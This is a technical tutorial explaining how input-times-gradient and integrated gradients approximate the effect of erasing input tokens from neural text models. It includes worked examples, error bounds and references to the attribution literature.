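# Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients as estimates of the effect of removing input tokens

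## What it means to remove a token, and how its effect is defined

Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients estimate how much each word of a text contributed to a neural network's output. Both are feature attribution methods, which explain a single output by assigning a number to each part of the input. People use them on text classifiers and language models to find out, for instance, which words of a film review led a classifier to label it positive, or which lines of a long prompt an answer depends on.

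To judge whether an attribution is correct, we need something to compare it with. The most direct choice is the effect of removal, which we measure by taking one word out, running the model again, and seeing how much the output changes. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients require much less computation than doing this for every word, and we can treat both as approximations of it. How good these approximations are depends a good deal on what "taking one word out" means, and researchers have defined it in several ways.

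### From text to embeddings to a score

A language model does arithmetic, so text must first be converted to numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads as single units. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), which gives pseudocode for the network design behind most current language models, uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." This sentence has 36 units if it is split into characters and seven if it is split into words. Tokenizers in practical use fall between the two. Their vocabularies contain common words, frequent fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, so they can spell any word.

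Each vocabulary entry has an ID number that selects one column of the embedding matrix. This column is the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly small open model, as having 248,320 vocabulary entries and a width of 2,560, so a ten-token sentence enters that model as ten vectors of 2,560 numbers each. Many models also add a vector for the token's position, because the network would otherwise have no access to word order. We write x_i for the embedding of token i, and x for the whole list x_1, …, x_n.

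Both methods require embeddings to vary continuously. The model can compute an output for any embedding vector, including the one halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "bad", even though no token lies halfway between those words.

Attribution also requires the output to be a single number, called the score, f(x). In a classifier, the score might be a logit, which is the raw number the last layer produces, or the probability computed from it. With two classes, the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1.

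Generated text needs a different score. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), a set of techniques for tracing a response back to passages of the prompt, uses the log-probability of the whole response given the question and its context. This is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives each token as it writes the response. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) compares two candidate next tokens and attributes the difference between their outputs, to explain, for example, why the model favored "positive" over "negative". The score can also come from a reward model, a network that rates steps of reasoning. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rating of a step to the tokens in it.

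### The gradient with respect to an embedding

The gradient of the score with respect to the embedding x_i is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of x_i. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that coordinate changes and everything else stays fixed. If an embedding has three coordinates and its gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0), raising the first coordinate by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002, raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.005, and a small change to the third has almost no effect. For a small change δ to the whole embedding, the score changes by approximately the dot product of the gradient and δ, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

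The gradient gives only local information, the slope of the score at the current input. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), an early application of gradients to language, used the size of each derivative to measure how sensitive the decision is to that dimension of a word's embedding. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity from what it calls saliency, the marginal effect that a word actually has on the prediction. The two can differ greatly, because removing a word is usually a large change to the input and the slope may not stay the same over that distance. The score may rise steeply at the current input and flatten out nearby, or it may be flat at first and drop sharply further away.

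### The erasure effect

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, objected to derivatives on related grounds. They argued that reading importance off a derivative assumes the score is a linear combination of the input features, which they considered much too strong an assumption. Instead, they set one piece of a trained model's representation to zero, ran the model again without retraining it, and compared the outputs. They did this to single coordinates of word vectors and to units inside the network, and applied the same comparison to whole words.

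For a single input and a single token the definition is short:

E_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to zero)

All other embeddings stay unchanged. E_i is the erasure effect of token i, in exactly the form Bastings and Filippova give. A positive value means the token's presence raised the score, a negative value means it lowered the score, and a value near zero means the model's output hardly depended on the token in this sentence.

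A small example, simple enough to solve by hand, will serve as a test case for the estimates. Suppose a classifier reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. One token, say "superb", contributes 6 to the logit, and the rest of the sentence contributes −2. Let a number a scale the embedding of "superb", so that a = 1 leaves the token in place and a = 0 replaces its embedding with the zero vector. The token's contribution is then 6a, and the score is

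f = σ(6a − 2)

Erasing the token lowers the logit from 4 to −2 and the score from 0.982 to 0.119. The exact erasure effect is the difference between the two scores, 0.863. This example is simpler than any real network because the contributions add up and the only nonlinearity is the sigmoid at the end.

The size of the effect depends on the chosen score. The same erasure can change the logit by 6, the log-probability by about 2.11, and the probability by 0.863, so an effect of 0.863 in one study and an effect of 6 in another may come from the same erasure.

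Li and colleagues used an importance score slightly different from E_i: the relative change in the model's log-loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), averaged over examples. In a sentiment task, their strongest model, a bidirectional recurrent network, gave "masterpiece" a score of 104, the highest of any word. If the model gives the correct label for one review a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If erasing a word adds 104 times that amount, the probability falls to about 0.35. That is a large drop, but 104 looks so large partly because the loss started close to zero.

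Li and colleagues' negative scores are at least as informative as their positive ones. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a phrase from a very positive review, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning that removing the word reduced the model's loss by 82%. They collected such cases to diagnose errors and found sentiment words whose sentiment the context had reversed or neutralized.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Most later papers subtract in the order used above, full input minus erased input, but *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) subtracts in the opposite order, so a helpful token gets a negative number. The formula printed in the 2016 work subtracts the loss after erasure from the loss before and divides by the loss before. This can never give more than 1, but the tables include a value of 104, so they must follow the reverse order.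 From here on, a positive value means that erasing the token lowers the score.

A token can be removed by zeroing its embedding, by deleting it and closing the gap, or by replacing it with a mask token or a padding token. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses deletion. These methods can give different effects for the same word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that their ranking of attribution methods changed considerably with the kind of replacement they used for the test.

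### Erasing several tokens at once

The definition extends directly to a set S of tokens. The joint erasure effect of S is

E_S = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to zero for every i in S)

and S may contain the whole input. Nothing guarantees that a joint effect equals the sum of the single ones. Give the film review a second token, "flawless", that also contributes 6 to the logit. The full logit is now 10 and the score is 0.99995. Erasing either word alone leaves a logit of 4, and the score drops by only 0.018. Erasing both takes it down to 0.119, a joint effect of 0.881, while the two single effects sum to 0.036. Anyone who looked only at the single effects would conclude that neither word mattered much.

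How common this is seems to depend on the size of the pieces removed. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with several paragraphs of supporting text. They compared the effect of deleting a whole paragraph with the summed effects of deleting its sentences one at a time, and found a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the sum usually tracks the effect of deleting the paragraph, although a correlation across many paragraphs can stay high even when the sum is badly wrong for a few pairs of redundant sentences.

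Feng and colleagues found much more erratic behaviour at the level of words. They shortened questions by repeatedly removing the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In the sign convention used here, removing all the other words together had an effect of −0.13. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only one supposedly unimportant word had been removed in between. The effect of erasing a token therefore depends on which other tokens are present, and it can change when just one of them is removed.

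Searching for joint effects is also hard. Li and colleagues wanted to find the smallest set of words whose removal would change a model's decision about a hotel review. The reviews averaged 120 words, and 120 words have about 10^36 subsets. Li and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a second model to propose words for removal, with a larger reward for smaller sets that changed the decision.

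### What the direct computation costs

Leave-one-out computes the effect of removing each token by brute force. It runs the model once on the full input, then once more for each token with only that token removed. An input of n tokens therefore needs n + 1 forward passes (complete runs of the model from input to output).

For a sentence and a small classifier, leave-one-out is practical and is the right thing to compute. With longer prompts, it needs more passes, and each pass takes more computation. A common rule of thumb, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also use, is that one pass takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter per token. An 8-billion-parameter model then needs roughly 1.6 × 10^13 operations for one pass over a 1,000-token prompt, and about a thousand times that for leave-one-out. If the prompt is ten times longer, leave-one-out takes a hundred times as many operations.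 *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models for contexts of a million tokens, where leave-one-out would require a million and one passes over about a million tokens each.

Some of this work is redundant. In a model that processes text from left to right, the internal values at each position depend only on that position and the ones before it, so everything computed before the removed passage remains valid. Reusing those values saves about half the arithmetic and leaves the answers unchanged, apart from rounding. The other techniques in *AttriBoT* are approximations. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel score whole paragraphs first and then the sentences inside the highest-scoring ones, or use a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Combinations of these techniques are more than 300 times faster when removing passages of text rather than single tokens.

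*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) calls exact leave-one-out "likely to be intractable for large n". To reduce the number of runs, it gives an algorithm that estimates all n values from randomised runs of the model. The algorithm needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε runs to reach an error proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 215 multiplied by an unspecified constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million.

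The guarantee holds with high probability, and only for models that satisfy a stability condition, which requires the higher-order terms in the model's response to partial removal to shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues also fade tokens out through the model's attention scores instead of zeroing embeddings. They estimate the score without the token, so the token's effect is the full score minus their estimate. Their experiments on the small model Llama-3.2-1B are consistent with the stability condition, but it is not known whether much larger models satisfy it.

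A couple of hundred runs is still a lot when every answer a model gives, or every training example, needs an attribution. Wu and colleagues need a value for each token of every response during training, so N extra passes per response would be infeasible. They use a linear estimate built from the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass for all the tokens together.

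## Input-times-gradient: one linear step to zero

Erasing a token moves its embedding to zero, so the direction and distance of the move are known. The gradient gives the slope of the score in that direction. Input-times-gradient multiplies the slope by the distance to estimate the change in the score, without running the model on the erased input.

### Deriving the estimate

Suppose we add a small change δ_j to each embedding x_j. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the score near x with a linear function that has the same value and the same slope at x:

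f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ_1 · ∇_1 f(x) + … + δ_n · ∇_n f(x)

Here ∇_j f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to x_j, and each dot is a dot product. To erase token i, we choose δ_i = −x_i, which takes its embedding to zero, and we set every other δ_j to zero. Only one term of the sum remains:

f(x with x_i set to zero) ≈ f(x) − x_i · ∇_i f(x)

Subtracting both sides from f(x) gives the erasure effect:

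E_i ≈ x_i · ∇_i f(x)

For example, if the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0), as in the previous section, and the embedding is (1, −2, 3), the estimate is 0.2 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2) + 0 × 3 = 1.2. Erasing the token should therefore lower the score by about 1.2. The third coordinate of the embedding is the largest, but it adds nothing to the estimate because its gradient is 0.

Liu and colleagues give this derivation in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* for a whole set of words at once. A linear function has no terms that combine two embeddings, so the estimate for the set is the sum of the estimates for its words. To find the s words with the largest estimated joint effect, we only have to sort the dot products and take the top s. True effects do not add up this way, so Li and colleagues needed a second model for their search.

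If another vector b_i stands for "token absent", such as the embedding of a mask token, the change is δ_i = b_i − x_i and the estimate becomes

(x_i − b_i) · ∇_i f(x)

With b_i = (0.5, −1, 0), the example above gives 0.6 instead of 1.2. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that plain input-times-gradient implicitly uses a baseline of zero. For DNA inputs, where a vector of zeros stands for no letter, they subtracted the background frequencies of the four letters instead. The gradient is the same for every baseline, so trying another baseline takes only one more dot product.

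One backward pass computes the gradients for all n token embeddings. Backpropagation starts at the score and works back through the network. It computes the derivative of the score with respect to each intermediate value once and reuses it for everything that feeds into that value. Input-times-gradient therefore needs one forward and one backward pass for any prompt, while leave-one-out needs 1,001 passes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The backward pass needs extra memory because the program has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass.

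### The one-hot derivation and the origins of the method

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, reach the same dot product by a different route. They represent each word as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own ID and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this vector picks out the word's embedding. If we replace the 1 with a variable number a, the embedding becomes a·x_i, and by the chain rule the derivative at a = 1 is

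∂f/∂a = ∇_i f(x) · x_i

This a is the scale from the film-review example. The derivative is the change in the score per unit of a. Erasure changes a by one unit, so the derivative is also the linear estimate of the erasure effect.

Wallace and colleagues define a word's importance by deleting the word, and they describe the dot product as a simulation of that removal. But the dot product approximates the effect of setting the word's embedding to zero. It does not include the effect of shifting every later word by one position, which deletion also does.

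The formula predates this use. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) trained a network to classify film reviews, then used it to find the sentences that best conveyed each review's verdict. For each review, they took the opposite of the network's prediction as the label and computed the loss against it. They differentiated this loss with respect to each word's one-hot entry, which gave the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient. The network also computed an embedding for each sentence, so they applied the same formula to whole sentences.

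However, Denil and colleagues used the absolute value of the result and interpreted it as a measure of sensitivity, where a word has a large value if a small change to it would affect the score a lot. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, which would show whether the word supports or opposes the prediction. To test their ranking, they gave a separate classifier at most a fifth of each review's sentences. It was right 82.84% of the time with the top-ranked sentences and 73.20% with random ones, compared with 83.04% on full reviews. The ranking finds sentences that carry sentiment, but the test did not remove anything from the original network's input.

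In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied gradients by inputs for image and DNA models and identified the product as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of removing an input by setting it to zero. They also proved that layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same numbers if the network is piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted inputs). Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The paper mainly presented a new method, DeepLIFT, and used input-times-gradient for comparison.

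### Why the length of the gradient does not estimate removal

Some studies rank tokens by the norm (length) of the gradient alone, without using the embedding. Bastings and Filippova call this measuring sensitivity. The norm is the slope in the steepest direction, which may be quite different from the direction from a token's embedding to zero. For example, if the embedding is (3, 4) and the gradient is (4, −3), the gradient has length 5, so a small change along it would move the score quickly. But the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, because the direction from the embedding to zero is at right angles to the gradient.

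*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the gradient and input-times-gradient with an investment example. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each input by its gradient shows that removing the first would reduce the final capital by $105,000, and removing the second would reduce it by only $10,000.

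In a linear model, the gradient times the input is exactly the effect of setting that input to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who debug linear models regularly look at each coefficient multiplied by its feature value. They consider gradient times input a reasonable starting point for deep networks because the gradient plays the role of the coefficients. But a deep network's gradient, unlike a linear model's coefficients, changes with the input.

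### How large the error can be

Let g(a) be the score when token i has the embedding a·x_i and all other tokens stay as they are. Then g(1) is the full score and g(0) is the score after erasure. If g has a second derivative, Taylor's theorem guarantees that there is some point a* between 0 and 1 for which

g(0) = g(1) − g′(1) + ½ g″(a*)

The first derivative g′(1) is x_i · ∇_i f(x), which we already have. The second derivative g″(a*) is x_iᵀ H x_i, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the coordinates of x_i, taken at the point where the embedding is a*·x_i. Rearranging gives the exact erasure effect:

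E_i = x_i · ∇_i f(x) − ½ x_iᵀ H x_i

Input-times-gradient leaves out the last term. If the score becomes steeper as the token's embedding grows from zero to full size, the slope at full size is larger than the average slope, and the estimate is too high. If the score levels off, the estimate is too low.

We can also bound the error. If the curvature of the score along this line never exceeds L in any direction, the estimate is off by at most

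½ L‖x_i‖²

where ‖x_i‖ is the length of the embedding. The square matters because erasure is not a small step. Taylor approximations are accurate close to the starting point, and halving a step divides this bound by four. But we cannot choose a smaller step here, since removing a token always means going the full length of its embedding.

In the film review, where the score is σ(6a − 2), reducing a from 1 to 0.99 lowers the score by 0.00109. The linear estimate is 0.00106, which is 3% too low. For full erasure, the same slope gives an estimate of 0.106, but the true effect is 0.863. The second derivative with respect to a is at most 3.46 in size, so the bound on the error is 1.73, which is of little use because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

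The error is zero if the score is linear along the token's own line. We can then write the score as x_i · u + c, where u and c can depend on the other tokens in any way. With the other tokens held fixed, u is a constant vector equal to the gradient, so the estimate and the true effect both equal x_i · u. The estimate can also be right by accident, when the score curves up on one part of the line and down on another and the two errors cancel.

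### Saturation

The estimate of 0.106 is so low because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a logit of 4. Its slope there is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, and multiplying it by the token's contribution of 6 gives 0.106. Most of the fall in the score happens as the logit drops from about 2 to −2. Saturation means that the gradient at the input is close to zero even though a large change to the input would change the score a great deal.

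Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the estimate is exactly zero. Their network has a single input x and the output 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common neural network component, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so input-times-gradient gives 2 × 0 = 0. But setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1.

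Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this violates a basic requirement, which is that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero attribution. The curvature formula above does not apply to their example, because the slope changes abruptly at x = 1 and has no derivative there. For the same reason, the bound can be meaningless for ReLU networks.

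An abrupt change of slope can also make the estimate far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) consider a ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and 0 otherwise. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, and setting x to zero lowers it by 0.1. The gradient is 1, so input-times-gradient gives 10.1, about a hundred times the true effect. At x = 9.9 the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0, which is correct.

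They found similar jumps in a trained network. They generated artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, inserted short patterns to which two regulatory proteins bind, and trained a network to detect the patterns. The importance that input-times-gradient assigned to a stretch of DNA rose suddenly once the stretch matched a pattern moderately well, and hardly rose for better matches. As a result, it assigned too much importance to some weak matches.

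### Estimates with the wrong sign

When a score rises and then falls along the line, the estimate can point the wrong way. Suppose that scaling a token by a gives the score

1.5a − a²

The score is 0 when the token is absent. It rises to a maximum of 0.5625 at a = 0.75, then falls to 0.5 at a = 1, where the token has its full embedding. The slope at a = 1 is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the estimate is −0.5, but the true effect is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. The second derivative is −2 everywhere. Subtracting half of it from the estimate, as in the exact formula, gives the true effect, −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The estimate's error is 1, which equals the bound.

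The gradient is accurate for small changes here, since scaling the token down slightly would raise the score. But someone who removed all tokens with negative estimates, expecting the score to rise, would lower it. This error is worse than the one in the film review, where the estimate for "superb" was eight times too small but had the right sign.

### Choosing the score

In the film review, all of the curvature comes from the sigmoid, so we can avoid it by explaining a different score. The table shows four possible scores for the same review and the same erasure of "superb".

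| Score | Input-times-gradient | True erasure effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 6 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.106 | 0.863 |
| Log-probability of "positive" | 0.108 | 2.109 |
| Log-probability of "negative" | −5.892 | −3.891 |

The estimate for the logit is exact because the logit, 6a − 2, is linear in a. The estimate for the log-probability of "positive" is the worst in relative terms, at about a twentieth of the true effect. This matters for generated text, where the score is often a log-probability. When a model is nearly certain of a token, the log-probability is close to its maximum of zero and has almost no slope.

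The log-probability of "negative", by contrast, is steep when the model is confident that the review is positive, so the estimate is about 50% too large. Denil and colleagues computed something close to this, since their loss was minus the log-probability of the label opposite to the network's prediction. They chose that label to maximize the loss, and it also gave them a usable gradient for reviews the network classified confidently.

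With two classes, a saturated sigmoid does not change the ranking of the tokens' estimated effects within one review. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, and that slope is the same for every token. The sizes of the estimates are still wrong, and comparisons between reviews can be misleading, because a confident prediction makes all of a review's estimates small. Saturation inside the network is harder to deal with, since it can affect one token but not its neighbors.

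Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) applied input-times-gradient to the logit, the value just before the final nonlinearity. With several classes, using logits is more complicated because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The model has one logit per class, or one per vocabulary entry when it predicts the next token. The softmax function converts these to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so the added amount cancels.

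Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the amount added to all logits can be any function of the input. Suppose a token contributes 6 to the logit of one class, and we change the model so that the token adds another 10 to every class's logit. The estimate for that logit is now 16, although the model's predictions stay the same. The linear step is still exact, because the true effect on the logit is also 16, but 10 of that 16 does not change the prediction.

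Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". To test attributions by removing parts of the input, they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering an image classifier without changing its output probabilities. Attributions based on a logit then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while those based on the probabilities did not change.

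This can matter even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that separate training runs may produce networks that behave alike but have very different logits. It is less clear how often this happens. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look so orderly when they could be arbitrary.

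A simple remedy is to use the difference between two logits as the score, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do. Anything added to both logits cancels, and the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the softmax adds no curvature. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) make a related correction by subtracting the average over all classes. In a two-class model, the single sigmoid logit is already such a difference, so the exact result of 6 in the table does not depend on an arbitrary shift.

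These choices deal only with the last step of the computation. A transformer has many other nonlinear parts between the embeddings and the logits, including attention and normalization layers, and these may make the score curve considerably.

Using probabilities does not guarantee a meaningful gradient either. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradients of the loss can differ widely between two models whose losses are nearly the same. For example, suppose we add the ripple 0.001 × sin(2000πa) to any score. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.001, and it is zero at both a = 0 and a = 1, so it does not change the erasure effect. But its slope at a = 1 is 2π, so it adds about 6.28 to the estimate.

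### Erasing several tokens together

For a set S of tokens that we erase together, the same argument gives

E_S = Σ_i x_i · ∇_i f(x) − ½ Σ_i Σ_j x_iᵀ H_ij x_j

where i and j run over the tokens in S. H_ij contains the second derivatives that combine a coordinate of x_i with a coordinate of x_j, taken at some point on the line along which all the embeddings in S shrink to zero together. The terms with i = j are each token's own curvature. The terms with i ≠ j are cross terms, and they come from interactions: the slope for one token changes as another token fades out.

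A sum of single-token estimates omits both the higher-order terms for each token and the cross terms between tokens. Even if the score changes linearly as each token alone is scaled to zero, so that each estimate is exact, the cross terms can make the sum wrong. The number of pairwise cross terms grows quickly with the size of the set, from 45 for 10 tokens to 4,950 for 100.

In the review that contains both "superb" and "flawless", the sigmoid is almost flat, so the two estimates add up to about 0.0005, although erasing both words lowers the score by 0.881. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) describe a more extreme case, in which either of two inputs is enough to keep the output at its maximum. The gradient is zero for both inputs, and erasing either one alone has no effect. The estimates are therefore exact for single erasures but do not show the effect of erasing both inputs together.

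Making each token's score more accurate cannot solve this. Ten tokens have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own joint effect, and an attribution method has only ten numbers to describe them all. Ancona and colleagues proved that input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and leave-one-out with a zero baseline can match the joint effects of all subsets only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were. They did find one trained model that came close. It was a very shallow network that classified film reviews, and each word contributed to its output almost independently of context.

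## Integrated gradients: many small linear steps along a line

In the film review, input-times-gradient estimates the effect as 0.106, but the true effect is 0.863. We can get much closer by dividing the distance to zero into small steps and measuring the slope again before each one.

### Adding up the steps

Liu and colleagues do this for any set S of tokens. They place T + 1 equally spaced points on the straight line from the full input to the erased one. We call these points p_0, p_1, …, p_T, so that p_0 is the full input x and p_T is the input with the embeddings in S set to zero. From each point, a first-order step estimates the score at the next:

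f(p_(t+1)) ≈ f(p_t) + (p_(t+1) − p_t) · ∇f(p_t)

The dot product here runs over all the embeddings at once. Tokens outside S do not move, so they add nothing to it. Every step covers the same distance, one T-th of the line, and adding up all T steps gives

E_S ≈ (x − p_T) · [∇f(p_0) + ∇f(p_1) + … + ∇f(p_(T−1))] / T

With T = 1, this is input-times-gradient. With a larger T, the average of the gradients along the line replaces the gradient at the input. The average includes the gradient at the full input but not the one at the erased input, because each step uses the gradient at its starting point.

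The table shows the calculation for the film review with T = 4. Only the embedding of "superb" changes, and a is again the fraction of it that remains.

| Step in a | Slope at the start | Estimated drop | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.75 | 0.106 | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| 0.75 to 0.5 | 0.421 | 0.105 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 1.180 | 0.295 | 0.354 |
| 0.25 to 0 | 1.410 | 0.353 | 0.258 |
| Total | | 0.779 | 0.863 |

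Using four steps reduces the error from 0.757 to 0.084. The estimate is too low on the first three steps, where the score gets steeper as the token fades, and too high on the last, where the score levels off, so the errors partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues describe this as an approximation by piecewise linear functions. "Piecewise linear" here describes the estimated score, which falls from 0.982 to 0.956, 0.850, 0.555 and finally 0.203. The straight segments joining these values approximate the curved true score. The path through embedding space is a single straight line. Usage varies, however, and *IDGI* (2023), a paper on noise in integrated gradients, applies "piece-wise linear" to the small segments of the path. Some methods use a path that bends. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) use a path through points close to the embeddings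 of actual words. Their steps differ in length and direction, so they have to multiply each gradient by its own step before adding.

### The definition

As T grows, the average of the gradients approaches an integral. Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients directly by this integral. Let b be a baseline for the whole input, with a vector b_i for each token, and let

x(a) = b + a(x − b)

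be the point a fraction a of the way from the baseline to the input. The attribution of coordinate j of token i is

IG_ij = (x_ij − b_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x(a))/∂x_ij da

and the attribution of the whole token is the sum over its coordinates:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(x(a)) da

This path runs from the baseline to the input, while Liu and colleagues go the other way. The direction makes no difference, since both average the gradients at the same points. In the standard method all tokens move together, so S is the entire input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients correspond to Aumann–Shapley, a method from economics for dividing a project's cost among its participants.

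The integral corrects the single step's earlier failures. For the network with output 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is 0, but on the way from 0 to 2 it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true effect. For the score 1.5a − a², the slope falls from 1.5 at a = 0 to −0.5 at a = 1. Its average is +0.5, which matches the true effect in both sign and size.

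### Completeness

The attributions of all tokens add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline:

IG_1 + IG_2 + … + IG_n = f(x) − f(b)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Other papers call it conservation or summation-to-delta, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of these methods.

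The proof takes three lines. Let h(a) = f(x(a)) be the score along the line, so that h(0) = f(b) and h(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum of the tokens' contributions:

h′(a) = Σ_i (x_i − b_i) · ∇_i f(x(a))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of h′ from 0 to 1 is h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(b). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the IG_i, so the IG_i sum to f(x) − f(b).

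If only one token differs from the baseline, completeness gives that token the entire difference in score. Its attribution therefore equals its erasure effect and cannot be zero when the score has changed. We could compute this number from two forward passes without any gradients. We use integrated gradients on the film review anyway because we know the right answer and can watch the estimate approach it.

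Completeness requires the score to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling satisfy this. A hard cutoff, such as a score of 1 if the film review's logit is positive and 0 otherwise, is not continuous. If erasing "superb" takes this score from 1 to 0, the integral is still zero, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

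Strictly, the condition has to hold along the particular line we use, and even then it is not quite sufficient. For example, the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. This cannot happen in networks made of the parts above, because their score along any line consists of finitely many smooth pieces.

### The algorithm

We can rarely solve this integral on paper for a neural network, so programs approximate it with a sum. For a text of n tokens, the procedure is as follows.

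1. Choose a baseline vector for every token and compute the score at the baseline, f(b).
2. Construct T inputs on the line, b + (k/T)(x − b) for k = 1, …, T. The last of them is the real input.
3. Run the model forward and backward on each one and record the gradient of the score with respect to every embedding. The runs do not depend on each other, so the program can process many of them in one batch.
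4. Average the T gradients.
5. Multiply each coordinate of the average by the corresponding coordinate of x − b.
6. Sum over the coordinates of each embedding to get one signed number per token.
7. Add up the tokens' numbers and compare the total with f(x) − f(b). If the gap is too large, increase T and repeat.

Some programs summarize each token's coordinate contributions by something other than the sum in step 6. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes the uncertainty of a medical question-answering model to the tokens of its prompt. It ranks the tokens by the length of each token's vector of coordinate contributions, and this length is never negative. The lengths do not add up to the change in score, so *XU-RS* uses the signed sum for the check in step 7.

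Their work also shows a complication in computing f(b). They use other exam questions as baselines, cut or padded to the length of the prompt, but keep the original prompt's word positions and padding marks. The model can therefore score a baseline question differently than it would if it processed that question normally. The attributions can then add up exactly to the difference between the prompt's score and this altered baseline score, when we meant to explain the difference between the prompt's score and the baseline's normal score.

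Integrated gradients needs T forward and T backward passes, regardless of the number of tokens. With T = 50, it takes far less computation than leave-one-out for a 1,000-token prompt, but more for a 20-word review, where leave-one-out needs only 21 forward passes.

### How the error depends on the number of steps

Each small step is a linear estimate of the same kind as before, so we can reuse the curvature formula from input-times-gradient. A step of length 1 had an error of ½ g″(a*), and a step of length 1/T has an error of ½ g″(a*)/T². There are T steps, so the total error is at most

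M / (2T)

where M is the largest size of the second derivative along the line. Doubling the number of steps halves this bound.

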